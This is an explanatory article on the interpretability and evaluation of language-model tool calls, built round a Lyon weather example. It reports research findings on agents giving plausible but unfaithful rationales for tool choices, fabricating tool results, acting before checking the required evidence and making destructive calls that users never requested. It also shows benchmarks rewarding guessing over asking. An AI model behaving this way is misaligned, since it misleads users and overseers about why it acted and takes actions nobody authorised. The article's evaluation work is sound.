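# Interpretability of Tool Calls in Language Models and Its Evaluation Beyond Accuracy

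## What is a tool call, and what would it mean to understand one?

A tool call, or function call, is text in which a language model names an external function and gives the arguments that software should run it with. Tool calls let a model look up a price, send an email or query a database, none of which it can do by writing prose. A model that works towards a goal through a series of such calls is called an agent. Most research on tool calls measures whether models make the right ones, while interpretability researchers study why a model made a particular call and how to check that explanation. Most interpretability work directly on tool calls dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it uses small and mid-sized open models because researchers can inspect their internals.

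### One call, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "Will it rain in Lyon tomorrow?" The developer has given the assistant two tools: get_forecast, which returns a weather forecast for a place and a date, and search_web, which returns a page of search results.

Before the question reaches the model, software surrounds it with a good deal of other text. For each tool the developer writes a schema, a machine-readable description of the tool's name, purpose, parameters and their types. A stripped-down schema for the forecast tool might look like this:

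```
{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "description": "Returns the weather forecast for one place on one day.",
  "parameters": {
    "location": "string, city and country",
    "date": "string, YYYY-MM-DD"
  }
}
```

According to OpenAI's *function calling* guide, the system inserts these schemas into the system message, the standing instructions at the top of the prompt, in a syntax the model was trained on. The similar template in Anthropic's *Define tools* puts formatting rules first, then the schemas, then the developer's own instructions. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls everything around the user's request the prompt scaffold. In the prompts it describes, the scaffold and request together run to several hundred tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The question about Lyon is fewer than ten tokens long. The model never receives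 the code behind get_forecast, only the text of its description and, later, whatever the function returns.

Then the model writes. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token in view of all the tokens before it; software picks one, appends it and repeats. Write x for the request, T for the tools' schemas and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the call. The probability of the whole call is then

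p(y | x, T) = p(y₁ | x, T) · p(y₂ | x, T, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, T, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) describes a call as a pair, a tool name and a set of arguments, and both come out of this ordinary token-by-token process. No separate component picks the tool. For Lyon, the tokens might spell out:

```
{"name": "get_forecast",
 "arguments": {"location": "Lyon, France", "date": "2026-03-10"}}
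```

(The scaffold must have included today's date, 9 March, or the model could not have turned "tomorrow" into a value that the schema accepts.)

The tool has not run yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's program finds the call in the output and reads its identifier, the tool's name and the input, the three fields listed in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The program runs the function and gets back a result, such as an 80 per cent chance of rain. It then sends the conversation to the model again with the result appended. The model writes either an answer for the user or another call, and the process repeats until it makes no more calls.

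The forecast service receives none of the other text the model may have written. Models often write a sentence or a paragraph before a call, and this text counts as written reasoning if it is offered as the reason for the call. It can affect the call only by being in the context, where the probabilities of later tokens can depend on it. An explanation that the model writes after the call cannot affect that call.

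### Four decisions

A call like the one about Lyon involves four decisions: whether to use a tool, which tool to use, what arguments to pass, and what to do with the result. "Decision" here doesn't imply deliberation, only that the output could have been different at that point.

In some models, each decision occurs at an identifiable place in the output. When Qwen3, a family of open models, runs without a preliminary thinking stage, a special marker opens every call. Gong and colleagues point out that this marker is the first generated token exactly when the model calls a tool, so that one token determines whether a call is made. The tool's name follows, then the arguments. The model uses the result in a later round of generation, after the software has run the tool. Developers can also make some of these decisions themselves. OpenAI offers a setting that requires a call and another that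 forces the model to call a specific tool.

Any of the four can go wrong while the rest go right. The model might answer from memory that March is a damp month in Lyon, without calling a tool. It might choose search_web and retrieve a page of climate averages. It might call get_forecast with the wrong date, 9 March, or the wrong town, Lyon, Mississippi. (OpenAI's strict mode makes arguments fit the schema, but the wrong town can fit it too.) Or it might make a correct call, receive the 80 per cent chance of rain, and tell the user not to bring an umbrella.

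A wrong decision can also lead to a right answer. If it rains on both days, the forecast for 9 March still gives the right answer. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a real case. An agent had to count the characters in two text files and set a ticket's priority based on the counts. It ran the counting command on the name of the directory instead of on the files, so it never obtained the counts. It set the priority to 2 anyway, which happened to be correct.

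*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 real models and found that these failures vary separately across them. The benchmark has 750 tasks that need a tool and 250 that do not. In the tasks that need one, the tool returns a value that contradicts what a model would probably remember, so the final answer shows whether the model used the result. Qwen3.6-27B almost never ignored a result (0.67 per cent of these tasks) but failed to make a valid call on about 20 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B skipped the tool about equally often (21 per cent) and ignored the result on a further 30 per cent. On the tasks that needed no tool, Qwen3.6-27B never called one, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 98 per cent of the time. Soni's labels do not separate choosing the wrong tool from giving it the wrong arguments, so there is weaker evidence that those two failures vary separately.

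Whether a model should call a tool depends on the model as well as the task, so the question alone is not enough to decide it. Every model needs a tool for the Lyon question, because tomorrow's weather is in no model's training data, but only some models need a calculator for a given multiplication. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) runs each task twice, once without the tool and once with its use compulsory. The model needs the tool on task x if its score without it, s_NT(x), falls below an acceptable level. The utility of the tool is s_AT(x) − s_NT(x), where s_AT(x) is the score with the tool, and it can be negative. On 500 questions about real-world entities, the open model GPT-OSS-120B did well on 150 without web search, and compulsory search made 48 of those answers worse.

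### What "interpretable" can mean

Researchers use the word "interpretable" for quite different properties of a tool call. *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates* (Dang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats a call as interpretable when it comes with a justification that people can read. It extends the usual task of modelling p(y | x, T) to modelling p(r, y | x, T), where r is a chain of reasoning that sets out step by step how the model identified the function and filled in its parameters. A reasoning template, which is a fixed list of steps, governs what r must cover. In the Lyon example, r might be: "The user wants tomorrow's weather; get_forecast takes a place and a date; today is 9 March, so the date is 10 March." A developer who finds 10 March in the reasoning and 9 March in the call knows roughly where to look for the bug.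 But the definition requires only that the reasoning be readable, so reasoning that had no influence on the call would also satisfy it.

A stricter meaning is faithfulness, which requires that the explanation reflect what produced the decision. People often hope for this when they read a model's reasoning, but there are grounds for doubt. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites earlier work saying that an agent's stated reasons for using a tool may be after-the-fact justifications with no causal role in the outcome. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that reasoning traces are self-reports and can diverge from the causes of behaviour, particularly once tool results and stored memories start to dominate what the agent does next.

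In the remaining sense, an explanation is good if it helps an observer predict what the model will do or catch its errors. Someone who has read the reasoning about Lyon should guess more accurately what the model will do if the next user asks about Marseille, or about the weather last Tuesday. This is called simulatability. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) treat it as a measure of usefulness that is worth having even when an explanation is not strictly faithful, though their experiments concern yes/no questions, not tool calls.

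An explanation can have either of these properties without the other. A record of every number the model computed while processing the Lyon question would be completely faithful, but no one could understand it.

### Plausible and faithful

The most damaging confusion is between a faithful explanation and a merely convincing one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper predates tool calling in its present form, but the distinction applies well to it. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful,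 the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

The Lyon call shows how this can happen without any visible sign of a problem. The model writes that get_forecast is the better choice because it accepts a specific date, and calls it. When the developer swaps the order of the two schemas in the prompt and changes nothing else, the model writes that search_web is the better choice because the web has the latest information, and calls that instead. Both rationales are clear, and a reader who saw only one of them would probably accept it. But get_forecast still accepts a date after the swap, so the date cannot have been the whole reason for the first call. The order of the schemas changed the model's choice, and neither rationale mentions it.

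A model's choice of tool can depend on where the tool is listed and how it is described. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose between tools with identical listings, and a tool was about 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when it came first. Adding four kinds of empty praise to a description, including the phrase "A world-class weather forecast tool", raised the likelihood by about 43 points. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had seven models choose among interchangeable services, such as weather forecasting, after writing a short piece of reasoning. All seven favoured certain providers or list positions. A preliminary look at the reasoning found that models often gave no explicit reason for the specific tool they picked.

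It is less certain how far this applies to the Lyon case, since a forecast service and a search engine are not interchangeable. In Wang's smaller model, the effect of order disappeared whenever one tool plainly did not cover the region or language in the request. List order seems to matter most when the tools are otherwise hard to choose between, which is also when any rationale for the choice is hardest to fault.

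Asking people to rate the explanations would not expose the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was true of the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing the reasoning with a correct answer has a similar flaw because it rewards the reasoning the model should have followed, even if the model did not follow it. A developer who knows that get_forecast is the right tool will find an argument for it persuasive regardless of why the model chose it. The follow-up paper *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats pursuing plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

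Nor does an explanation have to be accurate to help people make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would be false every time. Similarly, if a model's reasoning about a tool call became muddled whenever the call was wrong, it would reliably warn users of errors without explaining why the model made the call.

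A little algebra helps to locate what a test has to find out. The joint probability of reasoning and call splits into two factors:

p(r, y | x, T) = p(r | x, T) · p(y | x, T, r)

If the second factor stays the same whatever r contains, the reasoning doesn't influence the call. If it changes, the reasoning has some influence but isn't necessarily faithful. For example, a paragraph that repeats the name get_forecast could make that name more likely to appear in the call, even if the paragraph's argument has no effect.

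An explanation can be useful without being perfectly faithful. Any explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so it will misdescribe the model's behavior on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for measuring faithfulness by degree, and for particular tasks or regions of input. This standard seems sensible for tool calls, because the same written reasoning could be a fair account of how the model turned "tomorrow" into 10 March but a poor account of why it preferred get_forecast.

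### Explaining behaviour and explaining computation

One way to explain a call without relying on the model's own account is to change the input and see whether the call changes. Swapping the two schemas was an experiment of this kind, which requires only the ability to send the model prompts. Gong and colleagues found that replacing a single verb in a coding request, such as "write" with "discuss", can make the model answer in prose instead of calling the tool. They kept only the pairs of prompts that showed this switch, so the pairs are well suited to studying the decision but are little help in estimating how often one word matters in ordinary use.

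The cause of an agent's tool call may lie many steps earlier. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a refund against normal business rules because its memory contains praise for an earlier refund. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) alters one step of a recorded run, lets the agent continue from there, and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. Shah argues that an agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out.

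Experiments on inputs can show what the call depends on, but explaining how the model gets from the prompt to the call requires looking inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a long vector of numbers that the next layer updates. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt is of special interest because the model computes its first output token from it. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to predict a property from hidden states, such as which tool the model is about to name.

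In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a method even simpler than a trained probe. They average the hidden states from two or three example requests per tool and match a new request's hidden state to the nearest average. This often identifies the tool a request needs before the model has written anything. But a separate text encoder given only the request did about as well on one of their benchmarks. The word "rain" strongly suggests that someone wants a forecast, and a hidden state could encode that information whether or not the model was about to call get_forecast.

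Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe can read by intervening on the model, usually through steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state and observing the output. Gong and colleagues computed the average difference between the hidden states for "write" prompts and "discuss" prompts at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. When they added this vector to the hidden states for held-out "discuss" prompts, the share of responses that opened with a tool call rose from 0% to 100%.

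## What does an accuracy score leave out?

Computing most benchmark scores for tool calls requires no access to the model's hidden states. Somebody writes down the correct call in advance, and a program compares the model's call with it. For the question about Lyon, the reference would be get_forecast with the location "Lyon, France" and the date 2026-03-10. The crudest comparison is exact match, character by character. It rejects a call that puts the date before the location, even though the software that runs the call would treat both versions the same way.

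Comparing syntax trees avoids this problem. A parser turns the call into a tree, with the function's name at the top and a branch for each argument, and the scoring program checks the names, types and values in the tree. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) built *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, now the standard benchmark for tool calls, around this method. The method extends easily to thousands of functions because the scoring program never has to run them.

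The tree comparison is still strict about values. If the reference lists only "Lyon, France", then "Lyon, FR" fails, and *Switchcraft* (2026) documents correct calls that BFCL's comparison wrongly rejects. EvalScope's *bfcl v3* describes a looser check, which runs the call to see whether it works. This check can pass a call with the wrong value, such as a request for the weather in Lyon, Mississippi, when the user meant Lyon, France. BFCL also includes prompts that none of the available functions suit, and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) explains that the correct response to these is to make no call.

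Longer conversations need a different scoring method, since several sequences of calls may do the same job. BFCL has 800 multi-turn items, set in simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) read the code that scores these items. After each user turn, this code runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. A state-based check requires the two copies to have the same publicly visible contents. A response-based check requires every result from the reference calls to appear, in any order, among the results the model has obtained so far.

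A forecast lookup changes nothing in the service, so in the Lyon example only the response-based check can catch a mistake. That check compares results rather than arguments, so if get_forecast returned only a percentage, and it was 80 per cent for both days, the mistaken call for 9 March would pass.

| What the model does | Exact match | Syntax tree | State and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the date before the location | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
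| Writes "Lyon, FR" | Rejects | Rejects, unless the reference allows it | Accepts, if the service returns the same forecast |
| Asks for 9 March | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects, unless both days return the same result |
| Searches the web, then makes the right call | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Answers from memory | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Makes the right call, then tells the user to leave the umbrella at home | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

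The bad advice about the umbrella passes because none of these checks covers the model's answer. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) makes the same criticism of tool benchmarks in general. When a tool fails, a model that invents a value gets the same score as one that reports the failure, provided neither gives the right answer.

### What the leaderboard rewards

Patil and colleagues found in 2025 that the best models did very well on single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory and long tasks. More recent results only partly match that finding. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), 14 models averaged 78.6 per cent on a sample of 309 single-turn tasks from BFCL v4, the current version of the benchmark. They averaged 95.4 per cent on tasks that required choosing one of several functions, but only 66.1 per cent on user-contributed requests that needed several calls at once.

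In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-5.4 scored 34.0 per cent on the multi-turn items. It ranked fourth of the eight models they ran, behind open models with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters. This ranking is separate from the public leaderboard and doesn't include the newest closed models. Liu and Han became suspicious of the scoring because a strong general model had ranked so low.

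If the user had asked only "Will it rain tomorrow?", without naming a place, a sensible assistant would have asked where. Half of BFCL's multi-turn items contain a turn like this, with a necessary value or function missing, and the official task definition says the model should ask for it. But the reference for that turn is empty, and the scoring program skips it. The model therefore gets no credit for asking and no penalty for guessing, unless the guess's effects cause problems later. The user is also a fixed script that never replies to questions. If the model asks again on the next turn instead of making a call, it fails the whole item.

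Each incomplete request in the benchmark has a complete twin, so Liu and Han could score how well a model decides when to act, which BFCL does not measure. For 223 pairs in which the requested call would change something, they averaged the rate at which the model attempted such a call when it had the information and the rate at which it held back when it did not. A model that always acts scores 50 per cent, as does one that never acts. On this measure, gpt-5.4 ranked first of seven models with 80.7 per cent, but it ranked sixth by the official score on the same incomplete items. Adding one line that told it to act without asking raised its official scores by 13.5 to 23.5 points in the categories they compared, with no detectable change in how well it decided when to act.

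The multi-turn checks also ignore extra calls, as long as the final state and results are correct. Kovalenko and Redchych replayed the logged conversations of 11 open models and counted any destructive call the user had not requested as a failure. They defined a destructive call as one that deletes data, reaches other people, moves money or acts in the physical world. The top model lost 14.5 points. The order of the models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.98), so the official score may be good enough for choosing between models, but it is a poor guide to what calls the chosen model will make while completing a task.

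### Skipped tools and ignored results

Soni's ToolFailBench tests a model's decision to call a tool separately from its use of the result. It has 1,000 tasks, split equally among finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, and plants surprising values in the tools' results. The model first sees the question and the tools, and either makes a call or doesn't. It then sees any result and writes its answer, without being able to make further calls.

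On the tasks that need a tool, a run can fail in three ways. The model may make no valid call (a skipped tool), call the tool but not use the result (an ignored result), or invent details that the tool did not return, such as a filing date (a fabricated output). On the control tasks, which need no tool, any call counts as unnecessary. A rule-based program and two language models label each run, and the majority label is used. The language models are included because a rule that looks for the exact returned value misses faithful paraphrases.

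Grok-4.3, from xAI, did best of the 19 ranked models. It called the tool and used the result cleanly on 86.33 per cent of the tasks that needed a tool, though its lead over the next two models is within the margin of error. Skipping the tool was the most common failure on these tasks for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Fabrication never rose above 2.42 per cent.

Models with the same score can fail in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B both used tools cleanly on 79.3 per cent of the tasks. But Claude skipped the tool on 15.6 per cent of tasks, less often than Qwen, and ignored the result on 4.4 per cent, more than six times as often as Qwen. A developer can find skipped tools by searching the log for calls, but an ignored result looks normal in the log, so finding it requires comparing the answer with what the tool returned.

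Size does not explain the differences either. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B have about the same number of parameters, yet Llama answered 8.9 per cent of the control tasks correctly without a call and Qwen answered 98 per cent. Another model, glm-4-9b, which Soni left out of the ranking, made no clean calls on the tasks that needed one, but several of its answers named a tool and gave a plausible value as if the tool had returned it.

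The labels are less reliable for ignored results than for skipped tools. Agreement among the three raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.53 for ignored results and 0.78 for skipped tools. The design is also somewhat awkward, because a model that had good reason to distrust a planted stock price and left it out of its answer would presumably count as having ignored the result.

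### Replacing the evidence

A value planted in a tool's output is informative only when it differs from what the model would have said without the tool. If the two match, a correct answer could have come from either the tool or the model itself. Two audits of models that work with images address this by changing what the tool returns or by removing the tool.

These models answer questions about a picture using tools that crop, enlarge or otherwise process it. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on five benchmarks of fine visual detail, comparing each model with and without its tools. They then replaced every crop the tool returned with a crop of the same shape from elsewhere in the picture. For three of the models, they also replaced one crop at a time, keeping everything before it unchanged.

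The last of these experiments gives a figure for each call. Let g be the probability the model assigns to the correct option minus the probability it assigns to the strongest wrong one, measured as if it had to answer at that moment. The "visual evidence gain" of a call is

gain = g(after the real crop) − g(after the random crop)

The text of the call is the same in both cases, so comparing them cancels out any effect of making the call itself and leaves the effect of the returned image.

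On V\*, a visual search benchmark, the gain was smaller than 0.01 in either direction for 81 per cent of calls by the model DeepEyes, 56 per cent of those by Qwen3-VL-8B and 29 per cent of those by Mini-o3. For DeepEyes, a real crop raised g by 0.412 on average, but a random crop raised it by 0.359, so the first figure alone overstates the evidence that zooming in helps.

The gain can be near zero even when the model uses the crop. Before 64 per cent of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, g was already above 0.95, so even a perfect crop could have added very little. The average gain for its other calls was 0.55, which is large. It seems that Qwen3-VL-8B can use crops but often requests them unnecessarily, while DeepEyes gains little from them.

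Replacing every crop had correspondingly different effects on DeepEyes and Mini-o3. DeepEyes went from 83.3 to 83.8 per cent correct, while Mini-o3 fell from 87.8 to 23.6 per cent. Some of that fall happened because Mini-o3 ran out of calls. Its reasoning often included a remark that the crop did not match the request, and it kept requesting new ones, reaching the call limit in 84.8 per cent of runs. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at the limit, accuracy recovered only partly, which is consistent with Mini-o3 having needed the real crops.

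The simpler experiment is to remove the tools and see which questions the model can still answer. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *With Tools or Because of Tools?* with two open agents that write code to process images, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme. They compared each agent with the same agent told not to use tools, and with a separate model that they trained without tool calls on data from the same pool as DeepEyesV2's training data. At least one of these two alternatives could also solve 93.2 per cent of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools. For Thyme the figure was 96.0 per cent.

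Those figures somewhat favour the no-tools side, which gets credit if either of two models succeeds. Comparing each agent with and without tools is more informative. On the questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, having tools turned a wrong answer into a right one 9.3 per cent of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.4 per cent of the time. For Thyme, the rates were 4.5 and 4.0 per cent. On the rest of these questions, about 81 per cent for DeepEyesV2 and 92 per cent for Thyme, having tools did not change whether the agent was right.

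Guo and colleagues also edited finished runs so that the agent saw only its call, with the result blanked out, or only the result, and then had it answer again. On questions about real-world images, DeepEyesV2's correctness was the same as in the original run 90.0 per cent of the time with only the call and 82.8 per cent with only the result. With no tools at all, the figure was 82.9 per cent. Making the call therefore seems to have affected DeepEyesV2's answers more than what the tool returned. Thyme showed no such gap, at 99.2 per cent with only the call and 99.4 per cent with only the result.

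It is unclear how far this carries over to other tools. These agents already have the whole picture, and a crop can only make part of it clearer. No model can answer the question about Lyon without a tool, so idle calls are probably much rarer there. Wang and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from training that rewards only the final answer, but they have not tested this. They point out that the same kind of experiment would work for text. For Lyon, researchers could have the software return 10 per cent instead of 80 and check whether the advice about the umbrella changed.

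### Acting without the evidence

When a call issues a refund or deletes a record, what the agent had found out beforehand also matters. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) test this with SafeActBench, a benchmark of 656 cases in six areas of work. In one example, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge, C2. The agent must first establish that C2 is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund. Looking up another charge, C1, doesn't count, even if both are for $49.99. A ledger records each fact the agent has established, where it came from and what it is about. A program then checks whether the ledger held every required fact before the agent acted.

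Lin and colleagues ran five models, each in two different harnesses (the software that passes calls and results back and forth). The ten combinations completed between 37.7 and 67.2 per cent of cases correctly. In tasks with a single action, between 37.0 and 66.9 per cent of the runs in which the agents acted had them acting before they had completed the required investigation. When the agents finished investigating before they acted, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93 per cent of the time. The weak point was therefore the checking rather than the call itself. A refund that the agent never checked can still be the right refund, and a test of only the final state would accept it.

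A smaller experiment used 43 of the single-action cases and made one decisive record unavailable in each. The three combinations tested acted less often, by 37 to 45 percentage points, so the record did affect their decisions. But they still acted in 46.5 to 53.5 per cent of runs. Similarly, a user might ask an agent to cancel a picnic booking if rain is likely, and the agent might cancel it even though the forecast tool has no entry for 10 March. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent called the tool that would normally return the missing record, though not necessarily before acting.

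Variations on the experiment make the behaviour harder to explain. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference. When the person making the request claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the agents acted much less often rather than more, in 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 cases, down from 23, 20 and 23. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a response to a claim that conflicts with the records, but their method can't confirm it. They state that the ledger measures observable support, meaning what information was available before the action, and not what the model internally relied on. An agent could therefore pass by looking up every required record, even if it acted for an unrelated reason.

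This limit applies to the other tests too. They can show whether a call was needed and whether its result made a difference, but not why the model made the call. The model that prefers get_forecast because its schema comes first still asks for the right town and date, so BFCL's checks accept the call. It reports the 80 per cent that the tool returned, which ToolFailBench would label as correct, and it would stop recommending an umbrella if the tool returned 10 per cent. The forecast is in the ledger before the model gives any advice. But when the developer swaps the two schemas, the model calls search_web instead.

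## Do reasoning templates make tool calls easier to inspect?

A developer who wants to find out why the model switched to search_web might start by making it write out its reasons in a fixed order before every call. Dang and colleagues, at the University of Notre Dame and Amazon, proposed a reasoning template for this in September 2025. They argue that it makes tool calls more accurate and more interpretable, but their experiments measure only accuracy.

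### The seven steps

The main template, which Dang and colleagues call Detail, has seven steps. The table paraphrases them and shows what a model might write at each step for the question about Lyon.

| Step | Instruction | What a model might write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify the functions whose descriptions best fit the request | The user wants a forecast, and get_forecast returns one. |
| 2 | Pick those functions | I will use get_forecast. |
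| 3 | Examine their documentation | It takes a location and a date. |
| 4 | Analyse the parameters: meaning, type, whether optional | The location needs a city and a country. The date must be YYYY-MM-DD. |
| 5 | Extract values from the request and convert them | Lyon is in France. Today is 9 March, so tomorrow is 2026-03-10. |
| 6 | Draft the call | get_forecast(location="Lyon, France", date="2026-03-10") |
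| 7 | Check the draft against the documentation and the request | Both values are present and in the right format. |

Steps 1 and 2 cover choosing the tool, and steps 3 to 5 cover its arguments. The template ends before the tool runs, so no step covers what the model does with the result.

The template also gives the model little guidance on whether to call a tool at all. Dang and colleagues summarize its second step as deciding whether the available functions are relevant, but in the prompt they only tell the model to pick. They also tried two shorter templates, both with instructions for when not to call a tool. In "Simple", the model must refrain if no tool is suitable or the request lacks information. In "Claude", which comes from Anthropic's documentation, the model must ask the user for any required value that it can't reasonably infer.

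### What happens to accuracy

Dang and colleagues compared no reasoning, free reasoning ("think step by step") and the template. They used Nexus, a benchmark of calls to services such as the malware scanner VirusTotal, and version 2 of BFCL, without the items that require running real services. Both benchmarks consist of single-turn tasks. The table gives some of the BFCL averages, in per cent.

| Model | No reasoning | Free reasoning | Template |
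|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-FC | 74.79 | 78.83 | 80.26 |
| GPT-4o, prompting | 78.52 | 78.70 | 80.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.75 | 66.70 | 69.65 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 77.33 | 62.25 | 73.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.55 | 48.94 | 46.88 |
| Mistral-7B, after training | 66.51 | 69.16 | 71.40 |

"FC" means GPT-4o used its built-in format for tool calls and wrote nothing else. In the prompting version, it wrote its calls as ordinary text and could reason first.

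Dang and colleagues tested the template without training in nine configurations. It beat free reasoning in seven of them and no reasoning in six. They report an average lead over free reasoning of 2.8 points on BFCL, but the nine results they list give an average of 2.1. Without Qwen-2.5-14B, which did exceptionally badly with free reasoning, the average is 1.0.

Qwen did best with no reasoning. Dang and colleagues suspect that reasoning disrupts patterns it learned from heavy training on direct calls. On Nexus, however, the template gave Qwen its best score (40.78, against 38.57 without reasoning). Mistral-7B often failed to follow the template or to format its output correctly.

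To fix failures like these, Dang and colleagues built ToolGT, a set of 10,830 worked examples that follow the template, and trained four open models on it. The trained models no longer need the template in the prompt. For comparison, they trained the same models on calls alone and on calls with free reasoning. Template training gave the best BFCL average for all four models, although its lead over free reasoning was only 0.4 to 2.2 points.

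Training on the template also led to lower scores on Nexus than only putting it in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 33.09 to 30.23, and Qwen fell from 40.78 to 37.05. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the training data having few nested calls, in which one call supplies an argument for another.

### Where the gain arises

BFCL's categories show which decisions changed. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B without training:

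| Category | No reasoning | Free reasoning | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests written for the benchmark | 86.35 | 81.91 | 84.96 |
| Requests contributed by users | 66.37 | 62.25 | 65.10 |
| Relevance detection | 40.40 | 52.25 | 55.36 |

Relevance detection means recognising whether any available function suits the request. The template's whole advantage over direct calling comes from this category, where the score rises by 15 points. Scores fall slightly in the other two categories, where the model has to produce a correct call. The pattern is stronger for Mistral-Nemo-12B, whose relevance detection score rises from 12.46 to 41.70 while both other scores drop.

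Free reasoning alone accounts for most of that improvement, having raised Llama's relevance score by 12 points. For GPT-4o-FC, the instruction to think step by step raised relevance detection from 67.32 to 84.95, and the template did no better, at 84.78. For Llama, the template adds about three points over free reasoning in every category, which recovers much of what free reasoning had lost in the two categories that require a call.

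It is also unclear whether the models became better at judging relevance or just less likely to call a function. The category combines requests that one of the functions suits with requests that none of them suits, and the published scores do not separate the two. A model that simply called functions less often would score higher on requests that no function suits and slightly lower on ordinary ones, which is roughly what happened to Llama. Soni's tests showed that Llama made many needless calls, so it had room to improve this way.

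The exact wording of the template seems to matter. Dang and colleagues trained Llama on each of three templates, called Simple, Detail and Claude. Detail had the best overall score, 74.10, against 71.27 for Simple and 70.20 for Claude. But Detail did worst on relevance detection, with 75.61 against 80.28 for Simple and 78.90 for Claude. With Mistral-7B, Simple again did best on relevance detection, but Claude did worst.

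This weakens the claim of interpretability, because the decision that changed most was whether to call a tool, and none of Detail's seven steps prompts the model to justify that decision. A developer could learn why Llama had stopped making a needless call only if the model happened to mention the reason under step 1.

### A gain with nothing to read

The results for GPT-4o-FC separate accuracy from readability completely. The template was in the prompt, but the model's output contained only the call. The BFCL average still rose by 5.5 points over the condition with no reasoning, compared with 2.3 points when GPT-4o wrote its reasoning out. (The FC version started from a lower score, so it had more room to improve.)

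The template c changed the probability of the call, p(y | x, T, c), without producing any reasoning r. It acted as an extra instruction in the prompt. A developer who adopted the template for this model would get more accurate calls but no more insight into them. An accuracy gain therefore isn't evidence that a template makes calls easier to inspect, even when the model does write out its steps.

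Even for the models that write out their reasoning, Dang and colleagues did not compare how well readers find errors with and without it. They also did not test whether altering the reasoning changed the call, or check how often the steps contradict the final call.

*From Language to Action in Arabic* (2026) describes a model trained to write a block of reasoning before each tool call and reports a "think-before-call rate" of 1.000 on 240 examples. This rate measures only whether a block of reasoning comes before the call, so a block that gave a false account of the model's choice or discussed something unrelated would score just as well.

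### Reasons written with the answer in view

The way Dang and colleagues built ToolGT gives more specific grounds for doubt. The requests and correct calls come from *ToolACE*, a collection of synthetic dialogues that several AI agents generated using a pool of 26,507 software interfaces. Dang and colleagues took the 11,300 conversations that were publicly available and turned them into 11,488 single-turn examples. They then produced the reasoning in three stages:

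1. GPT-4o-mini received the request, the tools, the template and the correct call, and wrote reasoning that followed the template. The instructions included the words "you must pretend that you do not know the ground truth information".
2. A language model received the request, the tools and this reasoning, but not the correct call, and wrote a call of its own.
3. A program compared the new call with the correct one, first by exact match and then by syntax tree. If they differed, a language model judged whether the new call was an acceptable alternative. Examples that failed were discarded.

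About 94 per cent of the examples passed the filter. It usefully removes reasoning that leads to a wrong call, but it is a weak test of the reasoning. Step 6 of the template is a draft of the call, so the model in the second stage could copy it, and the example would pass even if steps 1 to 5 were irrelevant or wrong. The procedure also has no comparison run without the reasoning, so the model may have been able to get some of the calls right without it.

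*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines post-hoc reasoning as steps that a model constructs to justify a predetermined answer and that do not reflect how it decided. By that definition, ToolGT's training examples are post-hoc by design. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) treats this as a general problem with reasoning that models write backwards from a known answer, and warns of misleading explanations "that merely justify precommitted answers".

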